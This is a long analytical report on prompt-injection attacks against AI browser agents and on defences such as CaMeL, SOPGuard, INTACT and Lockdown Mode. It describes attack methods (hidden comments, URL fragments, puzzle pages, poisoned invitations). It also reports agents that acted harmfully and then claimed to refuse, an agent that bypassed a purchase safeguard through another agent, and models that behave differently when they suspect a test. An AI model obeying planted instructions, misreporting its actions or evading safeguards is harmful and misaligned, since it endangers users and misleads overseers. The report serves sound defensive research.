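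The paper ends by recommending that people avoid these browsers for now. In a later FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the milder advice to be cautious, especially with Claude for Chrome. Some of their results were out of date almost immediately. Gemini could not type into a page in their early experiments, but Google released auto browse while they were still testing.

### Automated attackers

A program can replay thousands of attacks, while a person testing by hand can try only a few. But if the list of attacks is fixed, a developer can train a model to resist those attacks and few others. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attack to get past the particular defence it faces.

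Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe the field as an arms race in which attack research has beaten many known defences. They cite 2025 work by Pandya and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks fitted to a model's architecture to break defences that rely on extra training to make the model ignore planted instructions.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automated adaptive attacks on web agents. The system first records an agent doing a harmless task on a set of connected, simulated websites, and notes which parts of each page the agent uses. It then picks a place where an ordinary user could leave text, such as a comment or a profile, and writes instructions there tailored to the task. It runs the task again, and another AI model judges whether the attack worked. If the attack failed, the system uses the record of the run to try different wording or a different place, without human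 help.

The system found 44 attacks on four web applications. The attacks had ten different goals, such as leaking private data or preventing the agent from finishing its task. Three of the attacks crossed from one application into another, which the authors had not seen in earlier work on web agents.

The figure of 44 is a count of discoveries, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of being attacked. A longer search might have found more. The important point for a company is that an attacker needs little access. They have to watch the traffic between their own copy of the agent and its model to search for an attack, but they need only an ordinary account on a website that other people's agents visit to use it on those people.

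In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested many kinds of AI agents, including some that don't use a browser. They built working imitations of more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and wrote 3,876 attack tasks. After each attack, a program checked the state of the imitation service, for instance whether money had moved.

Agents built with Google's development kit did worst when an innocent user gave the task and a third party planted the attack, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. About a quarter of attacks succeeded against even the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers refined their attacks against a stand-in agent before using them on the others, so an attacker who adapted to one agent would presumably do better. But the models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have since released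 much more resistant ones.

Attacks through email, chat and calendars also worked much more often than attacks through payment, shopping and travel sites, where agents often ignored even obvious planted instructions. For the Chicago trip, that suggests the user's inbox is a bigger risk than Expedia. Some of the most effective attacks used harmless-looking requests in several applications, which together produced a payment to the attacker. A filter that checked each request separately might have passed them all.

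Chen and colleagues also found that some agents carried out a harmful action and then, in their final reply, refused to do it. A tester who read only that reply would have marked the agent as safe.

### Attack success rates from developers

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser agents, and its results have improved substantially.

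When Anthropic first offered Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to Jeffrey in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*. In one test, an email made to look like it came from an employer contained instructions to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic".

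*Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's digest of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that by April 2026 an attack on the model had succeeded in 1 of 148 browser tests without safeguards. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 3.7% of attacks on the later Claude Opus 5's browser use succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with safeguards on. The safeguards are detectors that scan what the model reads for planted instructions, and a separate program that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them.

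The 3.7% can't be a share of the 129 scenarios, since four would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%. It is most likely a share of attempts, with several per scenario. This makes it hard to compare Opus 5 with Mythos Preview, which looks better without safeguards but faced a different number of scenarios and perhaps easier attacks. Comparing the same model with and without safeguards is more reliable, and in that comparison the safeguards clearly helped.

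Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick tasks, in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, where an agent operates a whole computer through its screen. It did worse than Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces. Most of these tests ran without the extra safeguards that customers get.

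Gray Swan's benchmark allows some comparison between companies. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Because the attacks are fixed, it measures resistance to known attacks, not to an attacker who keeps adjusting. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Space Lab. Anthropic published that comparison and may have influenced which benchmark to show, but a tenfold difference is large.

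TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when prompt-injection attacks arrived directly in the chat, and more when they arrived through tools and outside content. The second result is the relevant one for browser agents, because nearly everything they read comes from outside.

Google's models have done badly in third-party tests. On an earlier benchmark of 14 models, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded up to 75.6% of the time against Gemini models, according to hugobowne. But these tests covered only the models, without the protections Chrome adds around Gemini. To judge how safe auto browse is, customers need results with those protections switched on.

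### One hundred hostile pages

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but a browser agent may meet many hostile pages. Suppose that each one has a 1% chance of taking over the agent, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that the agent resists all of the first 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = **63%**

How long it takes to encounter 100 hostile pages depends on how common they are. In an invented example, a company has 100 employees whose agents each read 50 pages a day, and one page in 10,000 is hostile. In a year of 240 working days, the agents read 1.2 million pages, of which 120 are hostile, and the chance of at least one successful attack is 70%. If only one page in a million is hostile, the chance is about 1%. A company therefore needs to know both how common attacks are and how often they work, but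 a laboratory test can measure only the second.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. If attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded 86% of the time by the tenth attempt and practically always by the 200th. The actual success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Apparently, attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

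The risk to users depends on how attackers choose their attacks, as well as on the average success rate. Suppose one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one at random and puts it on 100 pages has only a 1% chance of taking over the agent, though if the attack works, it works on every page. A competent attacker instead tries all 100 on their own copy of the agent, where nobody can see the failures, and publishes the one that works. Everybody who uses that agent is then vulnerable at the same time.

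For this reason, an attack success rate after many attempts is usually more informative than a rate after one. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A vendor could truthfully have advertised any of these rates.

### What zero successes can rule out

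The Decoder reported an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 with safeguards. That is correct for the 129 scenarios, but the true rate could be higher, because a short test can easily miss a rare event.

Suppose an agent resists 300 independent attacks. If each attack had a 1% chance of succeeding, the agent would resist all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher success rate would make this result even less likely, so testers can rule out rates noticeably above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of about 1%.

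If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the success rate, which for small *p* gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0.

For Opus 5, 3/129 is 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. At that rate, 100 hostile pages would have a 90% chance of at least one success. The true rate may well be far lower, since the test was too small to distinguish 2.3% from a rate such as 0.01%. If Anthropic made many attempts in each scenario, the evidence about those scenarios is stronger, but attempts in the same scenario are too alike to count as separate trials.

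The table shows both calculations. The middle columns give the chance of at least one success, and the last column gives how many trials without a success are needed to rule out the rate.

| True success rate | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 300 |
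| 3.7% | 31% | 98% | over 99.9% | 81 |

A company that expects 100 hostile pages and wants less than a 1% chance that any of them will succeed would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack. Few teams could run that many by hand. At the other extreme, the Washington researchers' simple injections failed three times in a row, which is compatible with a success rate of around 60%.

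### Chrome's simulated web

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* (November 2026) describes a private imitation of the web, with thousands of simulated sites, that Google built to test auto browse. It could run tests on the necessary scale. On the real web, sites change from day to day, and an agent that makes a mistake might buy something or post a message. In the imitation, each test starts from an identical state, and nothing the agent does reaches the real web.

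When the agent visits YouTube's usual address, the test system intercepts the connection and sends back a simulated page that looks like YouTube. Chrome would normally detect this by checking the certificate that proves a site's identity, so Google's engineers set up the test copy of Chrome to trust certificates they issue themselves. AI agents build the simulated sites from a person's description of what a user might want to do. One agent writes a specification, another writes the code, and others look for faults until the site works well enough.

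Google can also plant attacks anywhere in this web, at any step of a task. An attack might be in the visible text, an image, the labels that screen readers use, or the tools that some sites offer to agents. This covers many more routes than always putting the attack in the same place.

Google did this partly because of evaluation awareness, which is when a model infers that it may be in a test and behaves differently. Its engineers found that an odd web address or a site that seemed unfinished could prompt this inference. If an agent is more careful when it infers that it is being tested, attacks will succeed less often in the test than they would on the real web. The agent could also be more careless if it infers that the money and messages aren't real.

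Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it, so counts of voiced suspicion will miss some cases.

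None of these findings comes from a test of browser agents, and nobody has shown how much evaluation awareness changes an attack success rate. Testers could roughly measure the effect by running the same attacks on a crude imitation of a site and on a convincing one, then checking whether agents resist more attacks on the crude one. This comparison would miss the effect in models that recognise both imitations as tests.

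### Attacks outside the sample

Larger and more realistic tests would not solve the problem that Gartner raised. An attack success rate is an average over the attacks that testers thought of or their software found. The rule of three works only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so even 30,000 trials without a successful attack put no upper limit on how often a new kind of attack will succeed.

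Syros and colleagues point out that widely used test environments kept their applications separate. An agent could have resisted every attack in such an environment and still have been open to the three attacks in *MUZZLE* that crossed between applications. Similarly, an agent that never obeys a planted instruction would have an attack success rate of zero on any prompt injection test, but could still give its user the false phone number from a chat memory.

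In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI made a similar point about its own work, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The passage concerns tests of whether the model itself misbehaves, but the reasoning applies equally to attacks by outsiders.

Tests can still give indirect evidence about unknown attacks. If a vendor pays skilled attackers to search for a month, it is mildly reassuring if they find only variations on old attacks, but if they find three new kinds, there are probably more left to find. A customer could therefore ask how many attacks in the latest round were of a new kind, which may be more useful to know than the success rate.

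The Washington study avoids part of the difficulty because it assumes that some injection will succeed and examines what the agent could do next. The answer doesn't depend on how the injection works, so it covers injections that nobody has invented yet. If a browser gives its AI no way to submit a form, no planted instruction can make it submit one. A model that can submit forms but refuses to offers much weaker protection, because a better attack may get it to comply. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not always tell from the outside whether an agent lacked an ability or was refusing to use it, so a customer would have to ask the vendor.

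## Designs that limit harm whatever the attack

Most people want an agent that can submit forms, even though one without that ability is safer. Security researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an agent act while limiting what an attacker could do through it, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the attacker.

### Why models confuse text with instructions

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, an attacker can type SQL and the database will run it. Developers have a complete fix, the parameterised query, which passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text, whatever it contains.

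Nothing inside a language model enforces a distinction between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by marking which text is data or training the model to give the user's instructions priority. But David C still calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders may always find a way to trick it into using its privileges for them. Where the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

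Developers say much the same. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the model that plans Chrome's actions as "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Iqbal, 2026, *What It Is, Not What It Says*). A year later, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* still calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem". Training has made successful attacks on recent models rarer, but it hasn't ruled them out in the way that parameterised queries rule out SQL injection.

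Filters that scan pages for planted instructions have a similar weakness, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on five kinds of site, with 100 poisoned pages and 100 clean pages from the real web for each. BrowseSafe, a detector designed for browser agents, missed between 41% and 64% of the poisoned pages, depending on the kind of site. WebSentinel missed at most 1%, but it also flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean pages. The highest rate was for online forms, where so many false alarms would lead most people to stop using the browser.

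David C therefore recommends relying more on ordinary code that limits what the model can do, and less on keeping hostile text away from it. Such limits may take years to spread. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but David C says the attacks peaked only around 2010. Iqbal notes that it was still near the top of a 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, long after developers knew how to prevent it.

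### Planning before reading

If a user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice in the inbox and pay it, an ordinary agent reads the email before deciding what to do next, so instructions in the email can influence that decision. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the division.

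The first model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes the whole plan as a short program to find the latest invoice from this supplier, extract the amount and the account number, and pay the invoice. The second model reads the email and extracts the two values, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the payment.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent won't do so, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one, though it can still return a wrong value.

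A wrong value may be enough for an attack to succeed. If the second model returns the attacker's account number, the agent will carry out the correct plan but pay the wrong person. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and checks this record against a set of rules before every action. One rule might forbid payments to an account number taken from an email unless the number is already on the company's list of suppliers. The protection depends on the quality of these rules, which somebody has to write.

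Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control, and they developed it decades before AI agents existed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether its source is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see it. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits the labels. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so a cleverly worded web page can't override them. For example, the code can block the agent from putting confidential text in a public comment.

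However, the labels tend to spread, so once an agent has read one untrusted page, everything it writes afterwards may count as untrusted. David C mentions an even simpler rule: a model that reads someone's text has only that person's privileges. An agent that had read a stranger's hotel review could then do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't book a room on the user's card.

FIDES reduces this problem by selectively hiding information from the planner. Costa and colleagues found that this let agents securely complete a wider range of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. But blocked tasks remain common enough that the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats ways of completing them as a separate line of research.

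These designs suit email and databases better than the web. An agent usually has to look at a website to find the buttons, and look again after each click. But a planner that looks at the page is exposed to whatever an attacker has written there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write a complete plan in advance, with branches for every situation it expects. A separate model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies.

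Planted instructions can't add a branch to this plan, but an attacker can disguise a page so that the agent follows the wrong existing branch. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering" and warn that it could send the agent to a malicious website. For example, if the plan includes a branch for signing in, a fake sign-in page might trigger it. They conclude that planning in advance needs further protections.

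### Same-origin rules for agents

Wang and colleagues instead extended the same-origin policy to cover the agent. They first measured how easily an attacker could get around the existing policy. In each run, the user gave the agent one task on a mock private site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then another on a mock version of a site like Reddit, where the attacker had planted instructions to reveal the private data. Atlas revealed the data in about two thirds of 150 runs.

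Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page. If the agent summarises the text or calculates something from it, the result inherits the label. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard compares the label on the text with the page's origin. If they differ, the browser stops and asks the user. On the Chicago trip, the browser would ask before the agent copied a flight's arrival time from Expedia into the hotel's booking form.

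When the researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, the violation rate on their benchmark fell to zero. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer. They found no statistically significant loss in performance, but they ran each test only five times and could have missed a small loss.

Data could still escape despite the result of zero violations. Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result depends on users refusing an attacker's requests. It also depends on correct labels, and SOPGuard relies on the model to work out which earlier texts went into a new one. Labelling each new text with every site the agent had visited would be safer but would cause many false alarms.

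With the two strongest models tested, the labels closely matched those of human annotators. But an attacker can plant text meant to convince the model that a stolen card number came from the attacker's own page. When the researchers tried this, the violation rate rose only slightly, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible. SOPGuard makes leaks between sites much harder, though part of its protection still depends on a model's judgment.

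It also does not stop attacks that stay within one site. Suppose a planted instruction in an email makes the agent forward the user's other messages to the attacker. The agent reads and sends them in the same webmail service, so the origins match and SOPGuard allows the transfer. Preventing that would require a different limit, such as a rule about which addresses the agent may write to.

### Limiting each element to what it can do

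Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, starts from the fact that a browser has information about what each element of a page can do. A link can open another page and a button can submit a form, but a paragraph of text has no effect unless an agent reads it and acts on it.

Iqbal's design, INTACT, gives the model one page element at a time, along with the user's request and a bare list of the steps so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select it. Ordinary code applies the decision only to that element. A note that tells AI assistants to click a rival insurer's link can at most make the model try to click the note, and the code rejects that step because the note isn't clickable.

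INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element, and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party. Browsers normally treat whatever a third-party script writes into a page as the site's own content. Iqbal found that this practice misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements on the home pages of 1,270 websites.

To test INTACT, Iqbal planted one attack on each of 1,091 captured pages and told the model to obey planted instructions. The rates are therefore not comparable with those developers publish, but they show what happens when the model's own resistance fails. A conventional agent, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, but only as far as a request for the user's consent.

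INTACT protected much better against some attacks than others. When the planted text told the agent to act on a different element, the conventional agent followed 74% of attacks and INTACT let through 1.5%. When attackers tried to lure the agent to their own button or text box, the conventional agent followed 72% and INTACT let through 24%. A button marked "Continue" looks like a reasonable next step to a model that can't see the rest of the page.

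INTACT is also slow, taking a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 for the conventional agent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel could reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. INTACT's planner can't compare values in different elements, so on its own it couldn't work out which Chicago weekend was cheaper.

Iqbal reports that isolation reduced functionality on 3.7% of tasks. In these 40 tasks, an AI judge accepted the conventional agent's plan and rejected INTACT's. This is probably an underestimate, because the judge couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of the plans. Among the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both plans, the share was 6.5%. The test covered only the plans, so nobody knows how many tasks either agent would have finished.

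INTACT's guarantee holds only if the website is honest, so it doesn't cover a fake shop. It covers only part of the danger from the poisoned hotel review described earlier. If the hotel's own server delivers the review, INTACT treats it as the hotel's content. The review still couldn't direct the agent to the user's inbox, but the agent might click a link in it without asking.

### A hijacked checkout

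One of Iqbal's case studies is an attack on a purchase. A shopper's cart contains a backpack and a steel bottle. The card form belongs to a separate payment company and sits in a frame on the shop's page. The same-origin policy prevents the company from reading the cart, so it learns only the amount to charge. To find out what people buy, the company adds a text box outside the visible part of the page and labels it with a request for the names of the items. The shopper gives the agent a card number, an expiry date and a security code, and tells it to pay.

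An unrestricted agent reads the cart and the hidden box together. It enters the card details and types the names of both items into the box, so the payment company receives the names along with the card details. An attacker could use the same trick to ask for a home address shown elsewhere on the page.

INTACT's agent considers the hidden box separately. The model has the shopper's request and the label, but not the cart's contents, so it can't supply the names. The agent also asks the shopper for consent before it enters anything in the payment company's frame.

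The payment company still gets the card details, because the purchase requires them. If a criminal had taken over the card form, the shopper would probably consent to the payment as usual, and the criminal would have the card number. The hidden box could also collect anything the shopper had put in the request. For example, if the shopper had written that the backpack was a present for a named friend, the model would have that name when it considered the box. An attacker could also add a decoy button that distracts the agent and prevents the purchase.

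### Chrome's layers

Google combines several of these ideas in Chrome. Parker illustrates them with an agent that shops for a T-shirt. The model that plans the agent's actions reads the shop's pages, so planted text can influence it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto the action. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so an attacker can't write to it directly. Google Cloud credits CaMeL as a partial inspiration.

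In CaMeL, though, ordinary code enforces the rules, while Chrome's critic is another model making a judgment. The critic should flag an attempt by the T-shirt agent to open the user's email. If a planted review leads the agent to choose a worse T-shirt at twice the price, the critic is less likely to flag it, because the user asked the agent to add a T-shirt to the cart.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that has no access to web content decides which sites are relevant. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Data can pass only to sites on the second list. The first version, in December 2025, tracked only the second list. Ordinary code also limits the model to generating known public web addresses, because an address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site.

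A hijacked agent shopping for a T-shirt therefore can't reach the user's bank unless the gating function wrongly classifies the bank as relevant. Chrome is also designed to stop the agent from seeing frames that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements. But Iqbal points out that an advertiser's script can write text into the shop's page, and that text passes Chrome's check because it counts as the shop's content.

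A classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions, and Chrome asks the user before some actions. For one of these requests, Chrome uses a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical records. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause". Google uses attack success rates to tune all these protections, but Parker doesn't report how many attacks get past them or how many ordinary tasks they interrupt.

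### Approval fatigue

SOPGuard, INTACT and Chrome all leave some decisions to the user. This works badly if users see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

If hostile pages are rare, almost none of the requests people see would come from an attack. In Iqbal's study, 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, or about one in ten, would have led to at least one request. Suppose that each task involves one page and that one page in 10,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example. In 10,000 tasks, about 1,027 would lead to harmless requests, while the single attack would have a 12.8% chance of leading to a request.

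1,027 ÷ 0.128 ≈ **8,000**

A user would therefore face about 8,000 harmless interruptions for each one caused by an attacker. Someone who has approved several thousand requests in a row may well approve the next without reading it.

Many of the requests would also be hard for users to answer. In 58 of the 112 tasks, the third party was the company behind the site's cookie notice. In another 22, it was the site itself under a different name, such as travel-assets.com for the holiday rental site Vrbo. Most users have no way of knowing whether an address like that belongs to Vrbo or to a criminal.

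Iqbal counted requests and did not study how people respond to them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the counts are a reason to ask rarely and about things the user can check. A request to pay a particular hotel $412 for two nights is easy to compare with what the user wanted. SOPGuard's pop-up names the two websites involved in a transfer. Unless it also shows the text being transferred, a user who asked the agent to copy an address would have no reason to refuse a transfer that also includes a password.

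### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, avoids most of these decisions by removing some of ChatGPT's abilities. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and for personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of visiting the live sites, and it can't download files or use its agent mode. Planted text can still make it give a wrong answer, but even if the text causes the model to try to steal data, the model should have no way to send the data out.

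Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode and connected it to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, and the setting is meant to restrict the third.

A company that turns on Lockdown Mode for everyone keeps a chatbot but effectively blocks ChatGPT's agent mode. The setting doesn't affect network access for Codex, OpenAI's other agent, so the company would have to restrict that separately.

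In November 2026 the security firm Check Point disclosed a way around Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a separate feature that displays previews of web pages inside ChatGPT. The preview had its own restrictions, but content could escape them and send a user's chats to an attacker. The limits on browsing and agent mode didn't prevent this because the data left through the preview feature.

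A guarantee about one part of a program doesn't extend to the rest of it. Check Point's researchers concluded that AI security controls depend on the whole application around them, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, and add that more flexible agents give attackers more places to start. Browser agents are among the most flexible because they can visit almost any site and use the accounts there. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that data could still escape Lockdown Mode through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques".

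Check Point discovered a hidden vulnerability of the kind Gartner warned about, but it was an error in ordinary code, so OpenAI could fix it without training a model to resist attacks. OpenAI did so on 18 September, seven weeks before the public disclosure.

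## Flaws, attacks and incidents on record

In December 2025, Gartner's Dennis Xu warned of "hidden vulnerabilities yet to be discovered", a prediction that can now be checked against a year of published research. Some new flaws were almost certain to appear, because researchers find them in every major browser every year, with or without an AI agent. A better test is whether the later flaws were of new kinds, since a company will find it much harder to prepare for a flaw nobody has imagined than for another version of one it has read about.

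### Flaws published before Gartner's advice

In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found that Comet gave web pages to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a test with a hidden comment on Reddit. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, then posted both as a reply to the comment. Whoever wrote the comment could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

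Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but a day later Brave found that it was incomplete. Brave tested again in August, concluded that the flaw was fixed and published its findings. It later found that the fix still didn't fully work. Brave was building a rival agent, so it had a commercial reason to look for flaws in Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged this one.

Two variations followed in October. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that attackers could also hide instructions for Comet in an image of a page. According to aicentral's *open sesame*, the security company LayerX disclosed CometJacking, which put the instructions in a web address.

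In November a researcher at Cato Networks, another security company, published an attack called HashJack (Simonovich, 2025, *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*). It hides prompts in the part of a web address after the "#" sign, which browsers normally use to jump to a place on the page. The researcher found that the assistants in Comet, Edge and Chrome read this part. An attacker could send someone a link to their real bank, and the assistant would display the attacker's phone number as the bank's own. The bank's servers would have no record of the hidden text, because browsers never send that part of the address to the website. In Comet, the assistant could also send the user's account details to the attacker. The same prompts did not work on Atlas or Claude for Chrome.

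Microsoft fixed HashJack 68 days after Simonovich reported it. Perplexity took 111 days, partly because the service that handles its bug reports first closed the case as having no security impact. Google classed the behaviour as intended and had not changed it when Cato published its findings.

For about three months, three vendors had a written report of HashJack while their customers knew nothing about it. A flaw that looks undiscovered to a customer may have been reported to the vendor months earlier. Customers can ask a vendor how many reports from outside researchers are still open and how old the oldest one is.

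### Web pages, puzzles and invitations

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes successful attacks on several AI browsers. The company did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so customers who read about the attacks couldn't tell whether their own browser was vulnerable.

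In one attack, a page led the agent to sign the user into the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own. In another attack, the user asked the agent for a summary, and a direct message on Instagram made it leak the names of the user's contacts.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, two older attacks that web developers spent years building defences against. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is signed in, and that site accepts the request because the cookie is genuine. Browser agents make similar attacks possible again because they can't reliably separate instructions from data and they use the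 user's cookies automatically.

Trail of Bits also noticed that many AI browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security updates. This risk is known, since the missing updates fix flaws that are already public. A customer can check for missing updates by comparing version numbers.

In March, The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) reported two more attacks on Comet, by the security companies Guardio and Zenity. Guardio used the agent's running commentary to improve a fake refund page until Comet entered a user's login details, in under four minutes. Zenity planted instructions in meeting invitations that could make Comet send out files from the user's computer or hand over an unlocked 1Password account. Perplexity fixed the flaws that Zenity reported.

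LayerX published the BioShocking attack in June. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. The last step told the agent to copy the contents of a text box, and the page then redirected the agent to the victim's code repository, which contained login credentials. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six products tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome, copied the credentials and sent them to the attacker. LayerX's explanation is that the agents were "no longer tied to reality" once the game had made wrong actions acceptable.

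OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Perplexity closed the report without acting, three smaller vendors didn't reply, and LayerX said that Anthropic's patch failed. The attack worked on all six products, which shows that the weakness wasn't limited to one company's model. But LayerX could adjust its puzzle until it worked, so the result doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity presented the largest collection of flaws so far. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, it found more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In one test, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the sign-up page made Atlas open the user's WhatsApp account and invite every contact to sign up too, so the attack could spread from person to person. The instructions also told Atlas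 that it was in a test environment and that the WhatsApp users were fake.

In another of Zenity's tests, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on a signed-in Amazon account. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. The request involved no deception. OpenAI's safeguards had no control over what another company's agent would do at Atlas's request.

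Press accounts of the same research disagree about which product did best. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that only Chrome with Gemini did well, and that Google was the only company to fix every flaw Zenity reported. Gulf News reports that Atlas had the strongest protections. Even in Chrome, Zenity got Gemini to delete servers that a customer rented from Amazon.

### Attacks from other extensions

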